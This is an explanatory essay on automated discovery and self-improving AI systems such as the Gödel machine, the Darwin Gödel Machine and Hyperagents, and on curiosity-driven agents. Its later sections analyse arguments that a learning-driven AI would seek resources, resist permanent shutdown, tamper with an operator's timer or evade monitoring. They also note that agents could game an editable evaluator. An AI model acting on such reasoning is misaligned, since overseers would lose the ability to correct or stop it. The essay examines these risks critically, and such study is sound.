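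AlphaEvolve looks for objects that it can score, such as arrangements of spheres. Many of the most important results in mathematics are instead proofs that something is always true or can never happen. Proofs are harder to reach by gradual improvement because one false step may make a proof worthless, and it is not obvious how to score a failed attempt by how close it came. A proof checker can confirm every step of a finished proof, but people still have to make sure that the formal statement means what they intended.

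A counterexample can be much easier to check than a proof. For example, a single even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes would refute Goldbach's conjecture, and a computer could confirm it by trying every pair of smaller primes. Such problems suit automated search because a system can check and discard many wrong guesses with little computation.

### What is worth finding

None of these checks measures how important a result is. AlphaEvolve lowered the best known bound for a problem set by the mathematician Paul Erdős from 0.380926 to 0.380924. This and the 48-multiplication method are both new records, but mathematicians care more about the multiplication method because so many people had tried to improve on Strassen's method and because better matrix multiplication has many uses.

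So far, machthe discoveries have been important mostly because people chose important problems. The mathematicians Terence Tao and Javier Gómez-Serrano suggested most of the open problems on which AlphaEvolve made its discoveries. AM, which had to choose its own directions, shows how hard it is to choose important ones. One operation it invented tested whether two things were equal and then put the answer, "true" or "false", into a set. The operation was well defined but had no apparent use.

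The worth of a discovery is easier to measure when there is a practical goal. EURISKO could rank a circuit higher if it did the same job with fewer parts or less power. For pure research, a program might use a model to review its work. Sakana AI's AI Scientist, which appeared in *Nature* in March 2026, generates ideas, runs experiments, writes papers and reviews them. But this kind of reviewer is a learned judge, with the weaknesses already described, and a program trained to get high scores from it could learn to write papers that only look important.

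AI may also influence which questions scientists ask. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) found in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* that AI tools help individual researchers but narrow the range of what science as a whole studies, possibly because researchers move towards questions with plenty of data, where the tools work best. If so, AI could produce more discoveries while some important subjects get less attention.

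### Fast checks and slow experiments

The evolutionary method depends on fast tests. Suppose a search needs 5,000 candidates. If each test takes 10 seconds, one computer can finish in about 14 hours. If each takes three days, as growing cells might, one laboratory bench would need about 41 years. A hundred benches could finish in five months, but only if most of the experiments could run at the same time. That is hard to arrange because the method learns from one set of results before proposing the next candidates. Novikov and colleagues therefore treat tasks that need manual experiments as outside AlphaEvolve's scope.

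Proposing hypotheses faster speeds up discovery more in some fields than in others. Where experiments are slow, a program that does this mainly lengthens the queue of untested hypotheses.

It is harder to establish how much AI speeds up research as a whole. In 2024, a study by Aidan Toner-Rodgers on AI's effects on research attracted attention, but MIT later announced that it had no confidence in the data, according to an editor's note in Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?* (2025).

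Simulation can replace some slow experiments. Google's engineers tested AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule on a simulation of their data centres before using it in the real ones, where measurements confirmed the saving. But a simulator is limited by the knowledge used to build it. Lenat observed in 1983 that a discovery program working with a simulation of Newton's physics might find Newton's laws but never Einstein's.

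## Systems that rewrite their own improvement procedure

AlphaEvolve's search procedure is largely fixed, and EURISKO never rewrote its own without introducing bugs. A bad edit to an improver is worse than a bad edit elsewhere because it also harms later edits. A system that rewrites its own improver therefore needs a way to tell good edits from bad ones. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, chose the strictest test available, requiring the machine to prove that an edit will help before making it.

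### The Gödel machine

The design is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed mathematical statements that refer to themselves. The machine starts with a problem solver, which interacts with the outside world, for example by ordinary reinforcement learning, and a proof searcher, which looks for useful rewrites of all the software, including itself. Both are meant to maximize a utility function, a formula that scores the machine's prospects. In Schmidhuber's main example, the score is the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life.

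The proof searcher reasons from axioms that the designers supply. These describe what each hardware instruction does and costs, the machine's initial software, the utility function and whatever the designers know about the environment, which may be no more than a set of possible probabilities. The searcher uses a form of Levin search to run through programs that write proofs, and pairs each proof with a candidate rewrite. It is looking for a proof of this statement:

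utility of making the rewrite now > utility of carrying on without it

Once it finds one, the rewrite takes control of the machine.

Carrying on includes searching for something better, so the right-hand side already accounts for any rewrite the searcher would find later. Suppose a machine has 1,000 hours left and earns 1 point an hour. Rewrite A would double that rate immediately. Rewrite B would triple it, but the searcher needs another 100 hours to find B.

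| Choice | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Adopt A now, if A deletes the proof searcher | 1,000 × 2 = 2,000 |
| Skip A and adopt B after 100 hours | 100 × 1 + 900 × 3 = 2,800 |
| Adopt A now, if A keeps the searcher, and B after 100 hours | 100 × 2 + 900 × 3 = 2,900 |

A program that accepted every immediate gain would adopt rewrite A whether or not it kept the searcher. A Gödel machine would adopt A only if it kept the searcher, because otherwise the statement the machine has to prove is false. This is why Schmidhuber calls the rewrites "globally optimal". The machine also doesn't need a second improver to improve the first, because a proof that a rewrite is beneficial accounts for its effects on all later rewrites.

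The optimality is relative to the machine's axioms, its utility function and what its initial searcher would later find. The theorem does not guarantee that the machine will find any rewrite within its lifetime, and a machine with better axioms might do much better.

The machine can change almost any part of itself except those the hardware reserves, such as the clock. It may replace its problem solver, spend less time on proofs or add theorems to its axioms. If it will run for 100 years, it may spend ten of them building a faster computer. If the greatest reward comes from pressing one lever forever, it may delete its proof searcher. It may even replace its utility function, but only if the replacement scores higher under the current one.

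### Why nobody has built a full version

Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. A Gödel machine may therefore have to ignore some useful rewrites because it can never prove that they are useful. Schmidhuber replies that where no proof exists, humans "cannot do much either". But engineers usually try a change to a program without proving that it will help, and keep it if the results are good. A Gödel machine can also learn from experiments, but only by using the results as premises in a proof.

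The larger obstacle to proving that a change will help is practical. Suppose engineers wonder whether a coding agent would do better with a tool for searching through code. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that the answer depends on how the agent's language model was trained and on the tasks it faces. A proof would need premises about how billions of weights respond to the new tool and which tasks users will bring. Better theorem provers would not supply those premises, and testing the tool on 50 tasks is much easier than proving that it helps.

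Even with suitable premises, the search could take far too long, because it has the same enormous constant factor as Levin search. Schmidhuber did not settle which theorems designers should supply at the start to make a practical machine possible. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) says that implementations first became feasible with the arrival of powerful language-model agents, and one of its examples uses testing instead of proof.

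Schmidhuber and colleagues had already tested self-modifications in the 1990s with the "success-story algorithm", which let a learner modify itself, including the way it made modifications. At intervals, the algorithm checked whether the learner had earned reward faster since each change, and undid the changes that failed this check. The method needs no proofs, but it evaluates changes within a single lifetime, so a harmful change can survive if the environment becomes easier at the same time.

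### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine tests its rewrites on benchmarks. It starts with one coding agent, a Python program built around Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from 2024. The agent has one tool for running commands and another for editing files. The model's weights never change, so the system can improve only the software around the model. Each round has five steps:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents. It favours agents with high scores and few children, but every agent has some chance.
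2. A language model studies a record of the parent's work on the benchmark, proposes one improvement and writes it up as a programming task.
3. The parent carries out this task on its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts 10 benchmark tasks. If it does well enough, it attempts 50 more, and on one benchmark the strongest agents go on to a total of 200.
5. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent.

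The archive keeps weak agents because they may lead to strong ones. The best agent on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from Python projects, had two ancestors that scored lower than their own parents, so a system that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

The second benchmark, Polyglot, consists of programming exercises in several languages. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved by the first agent and by the best agent after 80 rounds.

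| Tasks | First agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot, the 50 tasks used in the search | 14.0% | 38.0% |
| Polyglot, full benchmark | 14.2% | 30.7% |

One would expect the drop from 38.0% to 30.7% when a system picks the best of many agents by an imprecise score, because the winner's score usually reflects luck as well as ability. The SWE-bench result also comes from tasks used in the search, so it is probably somewhat too high.

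Tests that played no part in the search give more reliable evidence. The best agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, twice the first agent's score. The best agent evolved on Polyglot gained less on SWE-bench, reaching 24.5%. The improvements also held with a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with which the first agent solved 19.0% of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%.

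The improvements were ordinary engineering. Agents learned to view a few lines of a file instead of the whole file, to replace one passage without rewriting the rest, and to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks.

The Darwin Gödel Machine tests how well its agents code, as an indirect measure of how well they improve agents. Because the agents are themselves made of code, one that gets better at repairing other people's Python should also get better at changing its own. To check this, Zhang and colleagues ran a version in which the first agent made all the changes. This version improved at first but soon gained little more, while the full system kept improving.

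Even in coding, an agent's score only imperfectly predicts how good its descendants will be. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, that guides its search by the performance of whole "clades", each consisting of an agent and all its descendants. An agent with a mediocre score can therefore still rank highly if its descendants do well.

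Outside coding, agents that do better on the benchmark may be no better at editing code. If the benchmark tested poetry, the system would favour agents that wrote better poems, but that skill would not make them better at editing Python.

### Hyperagents

A follow-up led by the same researcher, Jenny Zhang, tried to remove this dependence on coding. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, March 2026, revised in November) defines a hyperagent as a single editable program with two parts. The task agent does the work, such as reviewing a paper. The meta agent can edit both the task agent and itself.

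The Darwin Gödel Machine used a fixed prompt, written for coding, to guide the language model's search for improvements. Hyperagents has no such prompt. Its first meta agent receives little more than an instruction to modify any part of the code, along with access to earlier agents, their results and the number of rounds left. If a more careful procedure would help, the meta agent has to write it. The archive works as it did in the Darwin Gödel Machine.

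The main experiment covered two domains in the same run. In paper review, the task agent read a machine-learning paper and predicted whether a leading conference had accepted it. In robot reward design, it wrote the reward function for training a simulated four-legged robot. During the search, the reward function had to train the robot to walk forward. In the final test, it had to train the robot to get its body as high as possible, which works best if the robot learns to jump.

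Zhang and colleagues ran each version five times for 100 rounds. The table gives median scores on test tasks that the agents had not seen.

| Version | Paper review | Robot reward design |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents, with the first meta agent making all changes | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents, without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
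| Darwin Gödel Machine, with a new prompt written for these domains | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Existing solution designed by people | 0.630 | 0.348 |

The rise from 0.0 to 0.710 in paper review overstates how much the system learned about papers. The first agent scored zero because it did not give its answers in the required format, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that part of the early gain came from learning the format. Since the only possible answers are "accept" and "reject", random guesses in the correct format would score about 0.5. The gain over random guessing is about 0.2, and the gain over the reviewer that people designed is 0.08. The other zeros in the column suggest that most of those runs never got the format right. This is evidence that the evolving meta agent and the archive helped, but perhaps mostly with the simple problem of formatting.

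In robot design, Hyperagents scored 0.372, only slightly above the 0.348 that comes from rewarding height directly. Rewarding height teaches the robot to stand as tall as it can, whereas Hyperagents nearly always found a way to make the robot jump. Its lead over the specially adapted Darwin Gödel Machine was not statistically significant in either domain, but nobody had to write a new prompt for Hyperagents. In coding, it improved from 0.084 to 0.267 on the full Polyglot benchmark, and the Darwin Gödel Machine improved by roughly the same amount.

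The meta agents also built tools for themselves. In one run, the meta agent kept notes on earlier generations. It recorded that generation 55 had judged 63% of papers correctly but rejected too many. After a later edit overcorrected, generation 66 accepted 94% of papers and judged only 52% correctly. The meta agent then wrote stricter criteria for rejection. Other code tracked scores over time, or raised a warning when an agent gave almost every paper the same answer.

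### Measuring the ability to improve

Keeping records should help an improver in any domain. To find out whether it did, Zhang and colleagues needed to score meta agents separately from task agents, so they defined a measure called improvement@k, or imp@k. A meta agent receives a starting task agent and may produce up to k new ones. A set of validation tasks determines which of these is best, and then

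imp@k = test score of the best new agent − test score of the starting agent

If the starting agent scores 0.20 and the best of 50 new agents scores 0.45, imp@50 is 0.25. The meta agent must stay the same throughout the test, because otherwise the result would depend partly on how much it improved along the way.

Zhang and colleagues chose a new domain for the test. The task was to grade solutions to mathematical Olympiad problems by awarding 0, 1, 6 or 7 points, and the score was the share of grades that matched those of human experts. From each of the five earlier runs, they took one hyperagent whose descendants had improved a lot within a few generations. All five had worked only on papers and robots, and their median score at grading was 0.0.

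A hyperagent could do well here because of its task agent or its meta agent. To separate their effects, Zhang and colleagues removed all the evolved edits to one or the other, then ran every combination for 50 rounds.

| Evolved parts carried over | Lowest imp@50 | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| Task agent only | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.56 |
| Meta agent only | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
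| Both | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

An evolved meta agent alone produced nearly the whole gain. The worst run with one was four times as good as the best run with neither part. The starting task agent and the number of rounds were the same, so this is good evidence that the meta agents had become better at making improvements while working on other subjects. Agents from the specially adapted Darwin Gödel Machine showed no such ability, with a median imp@50 of 0.0.

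The size of the gain is again misleading, because the original task agent also failed at grading by using the wrong format. With four possible grades, random guesses in the right format would score about 0.25. Some of the 0.62 therefore comes from fixing a formatting fault, which a programmer could do quickly.

The advantage also faded in longer runs. Zhang and colleagues allowed 200 rounds and let the meta agents keep changing. Runs that began with evolved hyperagents improved faster early on and reached 0.640, while runs that began from scratch reached 0.610, but this difference was not statistically significant.

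Another experiment avoided the format problem by starting with ProofAutoGrader, a working human-designed grader. An evolved meta agent and its successors raised the grader's test score from 0.670 to 0.700 in 200 rounds. On the full benchmark, accuracy rose from 56.1% to 60.1%. These gains are much smaller, but they are better evidence of what the system can add to competent human work.

### What stayed fixed

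Hyperagents could not change the language models' weights, the tasks, the evaluator or the number of rounds. In the main experiments, they also could not change how the system chose parents. That rule gives each agent a weight of

1 / (1 + e^(−10(a − m))) × 1 / (1 + n)

where a is the agent's score, m is the average score of the three best agents, and n is the number of working children the agent already has. The system then chooses parents at random in proportion to their weights. Suppose m is 0.4. An agent that scores 0.5 and has four children gets a weight of 0.15. One that scores 0.4 and has no children gets 0.50, so the system is more than three times as likely to choose it. Even an agent that scores only 0.2 gets 0.12 if it has no children.

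In a side experiment, the agents could rewrite this rule as well, starting from purely random choice. They soon came up with a standard statistical method that favours high scores but adds a bonus for options the system has rarely tried. The average test score over paper review and robot design was 0.428 with random choice, 0.491 with the agents' own rules and 0.532 with the human designers' rule. These differences were not statistically significant, but there is no sign that the agents could write a better rule than the human designers.

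The fixed evaluator protects the experiment, since agents that could edit it might raise their scores by making the test easier. But it can also limit progress. The University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) explains that improvement slows or stalls once an agent has learned everything a fixed test can measure. A Cambridge team is working with NVIDIA and Flower Labs on a method to avoid this limit.

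Hyperagents stopped improving within a few hundred rounds, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that the fixed tasks and evaluator may be the cause. They write that the results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement".

### What would prove recursion

A controlled test for recursion compares an old improver with a new one. Both start from the same point with the same budget, and an outside evaluator judges the results, because each of these conditions rules out a different mistake.

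A fair comparison of two improvers starts both from the same agent, because improvement usually gets harder as scores rise. Suppose an old improver takes an agent from 30% to 45%, and its successor takes that agent from 45% to 55%. The second gain is smaller, which could mean that the successor is worse, or that it is better but had a harder job. If both start from the agent at 30%, and the old one reaches 45% while the new one reaches 50%, the new improver is better at that job.

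The budget should cover all the computing that each improver uses. The imp@50 comparison counted only rounds, but an evolved meta agent may call its language model more often in each round, up to a time limit, so some of its advantage could come from using more computing.

The outside evaluator must use tasks that were not used to create or select either improver, and neither improver may be able to alter the evaluator. The Olympiad test met this condition. The earlier experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine compared the full system with a version in which the first agent made all the changes. It did not fully meet the condition, because it scored both versions on the tasks that had guided the search.

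The test also needs enough runs to distinguish a real difference from luck. Suppose results typically vary by 5 percentage points from run to run, and the new improver is better by 2 points. By the standard formula, researchers would need about 100 runs of each improver to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At two weeks a run, those 200 runs would take more than seven years if done one after another. Five runs were enough for Hyperagents only because the difference was so large.

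Passing the test once would show one step of recursion. Showing that the process continues would require the new improver to produce a third improver that beats it. The process would be accelerating only if the gains for a given amount of computing grew from one step to the next.

AIDE², a system from the company Weco, shows how difficult it is in practice for a system to rewrite its own improvement procedure. Weco's report, *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), describes two nested loops. In the inner loop, a research agent improves code for AI research problems against a measurable objective. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's code to make it a more efficient researcher, but doesn't change the language models' weights. On a fixed evaluation budget, the outer loop repeatedly found improvements good enough to keep.

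That shows that the research agent improved, but not that the improver did. Weco therefore put one of the discovered research agents in charge of the outer loop. It kept producing improvements that the system accepted, so an agent that came out of the process could also run it. But Weco could not tell whether it was better in this role than the strong baseline agent, equally good or somewhat worse. Chance affects both loops, the errors compound, and more runs would have cost too much.

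The contrast with Hyperagents is probably partly because new improvers in AIDE² had to beat a baseline that was already good at the job. The first meta agent in Hyperagents had almost no instructions and often failed to fix a formatting error, which left plenty of room for progress. Rapid self-improvement over many generations would require improvers to keep beating strong predecessors, and neither experiment has shown that they can.

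## What a system whose goal is to learn would seek

Most of the systems described so far learn in order to do something else, such as fix software or grade proofs. Designers could instead make learning the objective, so that the system is rewarded for what it finds out. Its behaviour would depend on how they measure learning, and some plausible measures lead to very odd results.

### Novelty that an observer can learn from

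An open-ended system goes on producing new things with no final target. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, made this idea precise by adding an observer, who watches the system's products and tries to predict later ones. The products might be proofs, aircraft designs or game strategies. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's average error in predicting product number T after seeing the first t. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

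- **Novelty.** For any t and any later product T, there is a still later product T′ that is harder to predict, so ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T).
- **Learnability.** Seeing more products always helps, so ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T) whenever t′ is later than t but earlier than T.

Suppose an observer who has seen 10 products predicts the 20th with an average error of 5 and the 30th with an average error of 8. The rising error is a sign of novelty. If the error for the 30th drops to 6 once the observer has seen 20 products, that is a sign of learnability.

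A television showing random static fails the test because it stops being novel. Once the observer learns that each dot is equally likely to be black or white, no picture is harder to predict than any other. If somebody keeps switching the television to new and arbitrary kinds of noise, each switch brings something new, but the result isn't learnable because the earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

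A finished encyclopedia is open-ended to a reader only for a while. Hughes and colleagues imagine someone reading a fixed copy of Wikipedia in order of difficulty. New articles keep surprising the reader, and old ones help with new ones, as knowing what a derivative is helps with the chain rule. Eventually the reader starts to forget earlier articles, and the sequence stops being learnable. A reader with a perfect memory would get further but would run out of articles. They argue on similar grounds that a language model trained on a fixed dataset is not open-ended, although it can look open-ended to people, who cannot remember everything it covers.

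Whether a system keeps producing new things to learn from depends on who is observing it and for how long. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, kept producing strategies that surprised expert players and that they could learn from, but an observer who already knew perfect play would have found nothing new in them. AdA, an agent that DeepMind trained on 25 billion task variants in a simulated world, showed new abilities for about a month before the novelty began to level off.

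The definition of open-endedness covers what a system produces but not its goal, so a drive to learn needs a separate definition. AlphaGo, for example, was open-ended to human players even though its only goal was to win at Go.

### Rewards for learning, and a coin-flipping machine

Researchers have proposed several drives to learn. One way to compare them is to give a system with each drive a button that makes a machine flip a fair coin and show the result. The only thing to learn from the flips is that the coin is fair.

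Novelty search, which Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley introduced in 2008, rewards behaviour that differs from what the system has tried before. Its response to the coin depends on how the designers describe behaviour. If they record the results of 20 flips, there are more than a million possible records, so almost every session at the machine counts as new. If they record only where the system ends up, every session counts as the same and the system moves on. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) makes a similar point about a television. A learner that stops seeking images it has already seen will leave a screen that shows only a few, but an endless supply of new images could hold it forever.

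Another approach rewards prediction error, on the theory that a surprised learner has found something it doesn't yet understand. A fair coin gives an average reward of 1 bit (the usual unit of surprise) per flip, however long the system watches. A corridor whose next view the system can predict 90% of the time gives only 0.47 bits, so the system stays with the coin. This is called the "noisy TV" problem. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) tested it by putting a television in a simulated maze and letting agents change the channel. The television drastically slowed the agents' learning, though in long enough runs they sometimes learned to reach the goal consistently.

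In 1991 Schmidhuber proposed rewarding a learner for its prediction error, and he soon suggested rewarding the *fall* in error instead, according to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021). His *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008) states the idea in terms of data compression, treating data as interesting for as long as the learner is finding shorter ways to describe them. Suppose a learner stores 1,000 alternating zeros and ones as 1,000 bits, then notices the pattern and needs only 20. It earns a reward of 980, the number of bits saved, and nothing afterwards. A thousand coin flips take about 1,000 bits however long the learner studies them, so it earns nothing and moves on to other data.

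In practice, progress is hard to measure. A learner that adjusts its prediction after a coin lands heads will do better on that same flip, which looks like progress. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) tested an agent rewarded for this kind of one-step improvement in a world where some places changed at random. Its model of the world ended with an average error of 2.94, against 2.35 for an agent that had wandered at random.

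Laurent Orseau, Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter studied ideal versions of these drives. Their knowledge-seeking agents resemble AIXI but value observations and receive no outside reward. An *entropy-seeking* agent looks for observations it considers improbable, while an *information-seeking* agent looks for observations that change its beliefs about which world it is in.

Suppose each agent thinks the coin is equally likely to be fair or two-headed. Each then expects heads with a probability of 75%, so the first flip has an average surprise of 0.81 bits. Of this, 0.50 bits come from the chance that the coin is fair and therefore unpredictable, and the other 0.31 bits are information about which coin it is. If the flip comes up tails, both agents know the coin is fair. The entropy-seeking agent then expects one bit of surprise from every further flip, while the information-seeking agent expects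 to learn nothing more. In a world without chance, the two agents would behave identically, because they would learn something about the world from any surprise. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) notes that in worlds with chance the entropy-seeking agent "gets distracted by noise".

| Drive | What earns a reward | Response to a coin it knows is fair |
|---|---|---|
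| Novelty search | Behaviour unlike earlier behaviour | Depends on how designers describe behaviour |
| Prediction error | Surprise | Keeps flipping |
| Compression progress | Finding a shorter description | Leaves |
| Entropy-seeking | Improbable observations | Keeps flipping |
| Information-seeking | Changes in belief about the world | Leaves |

Drives that fail this test would produce fairly useless systems, which might do little except guard a coin-flipping machine. A drive that passes directs the system toward whatever it does not yet understand, so a better-designed drive also gives the system more reason to explore the world.

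### The argument that a learner would seek power

The worry about such a system rests on five premises:

1. The system pursues learning consistently across many situations.
2. Computing power, data, access to the world and continued operation help with learning in almost any field.
3. The goal is never complete, because there is always more to learn.
4. The system can make plans to obtain these things.
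5. Its goal gives no weight to what others lose.

If all five are true, the system has reason to acquire resources and to resist anyone who tries to interrupt it.

This is a special case of an older argument. In 2008 Steve Omohundro used ideas from economics to argue that rational systems with almost any goal would develop the same few drives. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) summarises these drives: such systems would try to become more efficient, keep their goals unchanged, gain resources and avoid shutdown. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom called this "instrumental convergence". An instrumental goal is one that an agent seeks because it helps to reach another goal. *Instrumental Convergence*, a web page from If Anyone Builds It that accompanies a book on the dangers of superintelligence, compares such goals to fuel, which drivers need wherever they are going.

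Omohundro and Bostrom wanted to predict the behaviour of agents whose final goals are unknown. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) lists information and cognitive self-enhancement among the commonly proposed instrumental goals. For a system that aims to learn, however, information is the final goal, and getting better at learning is the most direct way to reach it. Even a simple curious agent playing Atari games has an instrumental reason to keep its character alive, because death usually sends it back to a part of the game it can already predict.

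A system that aims to learn can sometimes learn more by pausing. If engineers want to switch it off for an hour to install faster chips, it should welcome the interruption. The argument that such a system would try to keep running applies mainly to interruptions that are permanent or that leave it less able to learn.

### Whether there is a lasting goal

The systems that companies train may not have learning as a goal. Thorstad (2026) points out in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that many versions of the argument that AI agents would seek power assume that these agents have goals and optimise them, which is not obvious. Even if a trained system acts as if it has a goal, that goal may differ from the one its designers rewarded. In one experiment that Thorstad describes, an agent learned to open chests with keys, but when keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests.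 Similarly, a system rewarded for learning might collect files without studying them.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that when an agent has several goals, staying in operation can help with one of them without helping with the whole set, once each goal is properly weighted. For example, an assistant that cares about both learning and following instructions might accept shutdown because following instructions matters more to it.

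Supporters can reply that the argument does not require a permanent goal. If a user tells an agent to learn all it can about protein folding over the next month, the agent has the same reasons to gather resources during that month. A distorted goal, such as collecting files, may be no safer, since the system would still need storage and network access. Designers could also program the objective directly into a planner, as in the theory of knowledge-seeking agents. The premise is therefore plausible for some designs, but it needs evidence about each system.

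### Deadlines and budgets

Developers can make the third premise false by giving the task an end. Hyperagents, for example, ran for a set number of rounds. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* gives the example of an AI whose only goal is to bring somebody a quart of milk as soon as possible. Hoarding resources or improving its own intelligence would be irrational for this AI, because either would only delay the milk.

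A deadline has a similar effect on learning. Suppose a system learns one unit an hour and could double its speed by spending 20 hours acquiring more computing power, during which it learns nothing. If it has 30 hours left, the detour leaves 10 hours at double speed, for a total of 20 units instead of 30. If it has 1,000 hours left, the detour raises the total from 1,000 to 1,960. The detour increases the total only if more than 40 hours remain.

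This protection has gaps. If the system could double its speed in five minutes, for instance by using a password it had found, the detour would save time even on a short task. A deadline also works only if the system cannot extend it or has no reason to. A system told to "learn as much as you can by Friday" has no reason to keep running past Friday. If it is told only to "learn as much as you can" and the operators control a timer that stops it, it has a reason to interfere with the timer.

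Confining a learner to one field has a similar weakness. AdA's novelty levelled off because its simulated world had a limited range of tasks. A system that aims to learn has more reason to look for a way out of its field once it has exhausted what it can learn there.

### What is useful to have may not be worth pursuing

Gallow also objects to the inference that an agent will pursue whatever would help it achieve its goals. A billion dollars would help most people achieve their aims, but few people try to become billionaires, because trying would take too much time and would probably fail. Whether an agent should pursue something depends on what that would require, the risks, and what else the agent could do.

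Gallow tests how far instrumental convergence holds by imagining a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are picked at random from all possible desires. For any two actions with different expected consequences, infinitely many desires would favour each one over the other. Gallow still finds three kinds of choice that Sia is more likely than chance to make: those that leave less to luck, those that preserve its desires and those that give it more choices later. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, cognitive enhancement, new technology or resources.

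The biases can also conflict, because a plan to gain power usually opens up more choices but leaves more to chance. In an online reply to a critic, Gallow admitted to having no idea which bias would be stronger in the critic's example.

Critics object to the way Gallow picks desires at random. In his model, how much Sia values one possible world is independent of how much it values another, even if the two are almost identical. Real goals usually have more structure. An agent that values a world with 1,000 solved problems will probably also value one with 1,001, and resources are useful for goals of that kind much more often.

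A goal of learning has that kind of structure, so Gallow's results about random desires offer little reassurance about it. But the risk of seizing resources can still outweigh the benefit. Suppose that seizing extra computers would double what a system could learn, but that its operators might notice and shut it down for good. If p is the chance that they notice, seizing the computers gives the system an expected 2 × (1 − p) times as much learning as not seizing them. It therefore increases expected learning only if p is below 50%. Good monitoring can remove the reason to seize resources without changing the goal, unless the system finds a way to avoid the monitoring.

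The system must also be able to carry out such a plan, as the fourth premise requires. An agent in a simulated maze cannot rent a server, but a language model that can run commands on a networked computer may be able to. Developers can withhold this access, but the same access to data, tools and experiments makes a general learner useful.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) formalizes part of the argument mathematically. It defines power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measures it by how well an agent could do, on average, across many possible reward functions. It proves that in environments with certain symmetries, keeping options open is best under most reward functions.

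Suppose a robot can end up switched off or in one of three rooms, and is designed only to maximise its average reward in the long run. The four outcomes have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4, in one of 24 possible orders. Being switched off has the highest reward in 6 of them, and one of the rooms does in the other 18. The robot avoids shutdown in three quarters of the cases because there is one way to be off and there are three ways to be on. The same reasoning applies to the game Pac-Man, where most reward functions favour staying alive, even though few of them resemble the game's real scoring.

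The theorems have limits, several of which Turner and colleagues state. The theorems cover agents that act optimally in a finite world they can fully observe, and real agents rarely act optimally. "Most" refers to a count of rearranged reward functions, and developers do not choose rewards at random from that set. The theorems also do not establish when an agent that gains power would take it from people.

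Later work relaxed the first of these limits. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) has a related result for slightly suboptimal agents. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) does not require optimal behaviour, only that changing a system's settings can redirect its choices. Even a simple rule with six settings qualifies if it picks option A in one setting and option B in the other five. A rule that picks A in every setting does not qualify, because changing the setting never changes its choice.

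Counting reward functions matters less once we know the goal. In the robot example, each outcome has a fixed reward, so the robot can stay in the best room forever. A learner cannot do this, because once it understands a room, it has nothing left to learn there. It would never learn anything from being switched off, so any outcome with something left to learn is better.

What such a system would seek depends on whose learning is the goal. If the goal is for the system itself to learn, permanent shutdown is the worst outcome. If the goal is for people to know more, shutdown may do little to hinder it, and the system should accept replacement by a faster learner.

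### What others lose

The fifth premise is true by definition of an ideal information-seeking agent, because such an agent values only information. If nobody has ever seen what happens when all of a particular dam's gates open at once, opening them has some value to the agent, and harm to the people downstream does not reduce that value.

Thorstad doubts that realistic systems would be so indifferent. Money would help him achieve many of his aims, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. He distinguishes three claims that tend to get conflated in the argument: that power would be useful to many agents, that many agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Only the last claim supports a prediction of catastrophe, and it needs much stronger evidence than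 the others.

Thorstad also argues that language models understand moral limits that older systems did not. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Its answer is evidence that the model can recognise the usual moral standards, but weaker evidence about how an agent would act during months of work on a goal, with nobody asking it about ethics.

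Some concern for others may not be enough to prevent harm if the goal has no upper limit. If a system counts a certain harm as −1,000 and each new discovery as +1, it will accept the harm for any plan it expects to produce more than 1,000 extra discoveries. Thorstad calls this kind of problem "rapid swamping" and asks why anyone should expect developers to build and deploy agents that have it. That is a fair challenge for an agent with many ordinary goals, but an agent designed to learn without end has no obvious ceiling on its possible gains. Developers could cap the value of learning, or rule out certain harms whatever the benefit, but they would have to do so deliberately.

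The argument therefore applies most strongly to a system that plans well, pursues learning for its own sake without limit, and has few other goals. None of the systems described so far fits that description. Mixed goals, short tasks, restricted access and good monitoring each weaken the argument.

### Discoveries that nobody can foresee

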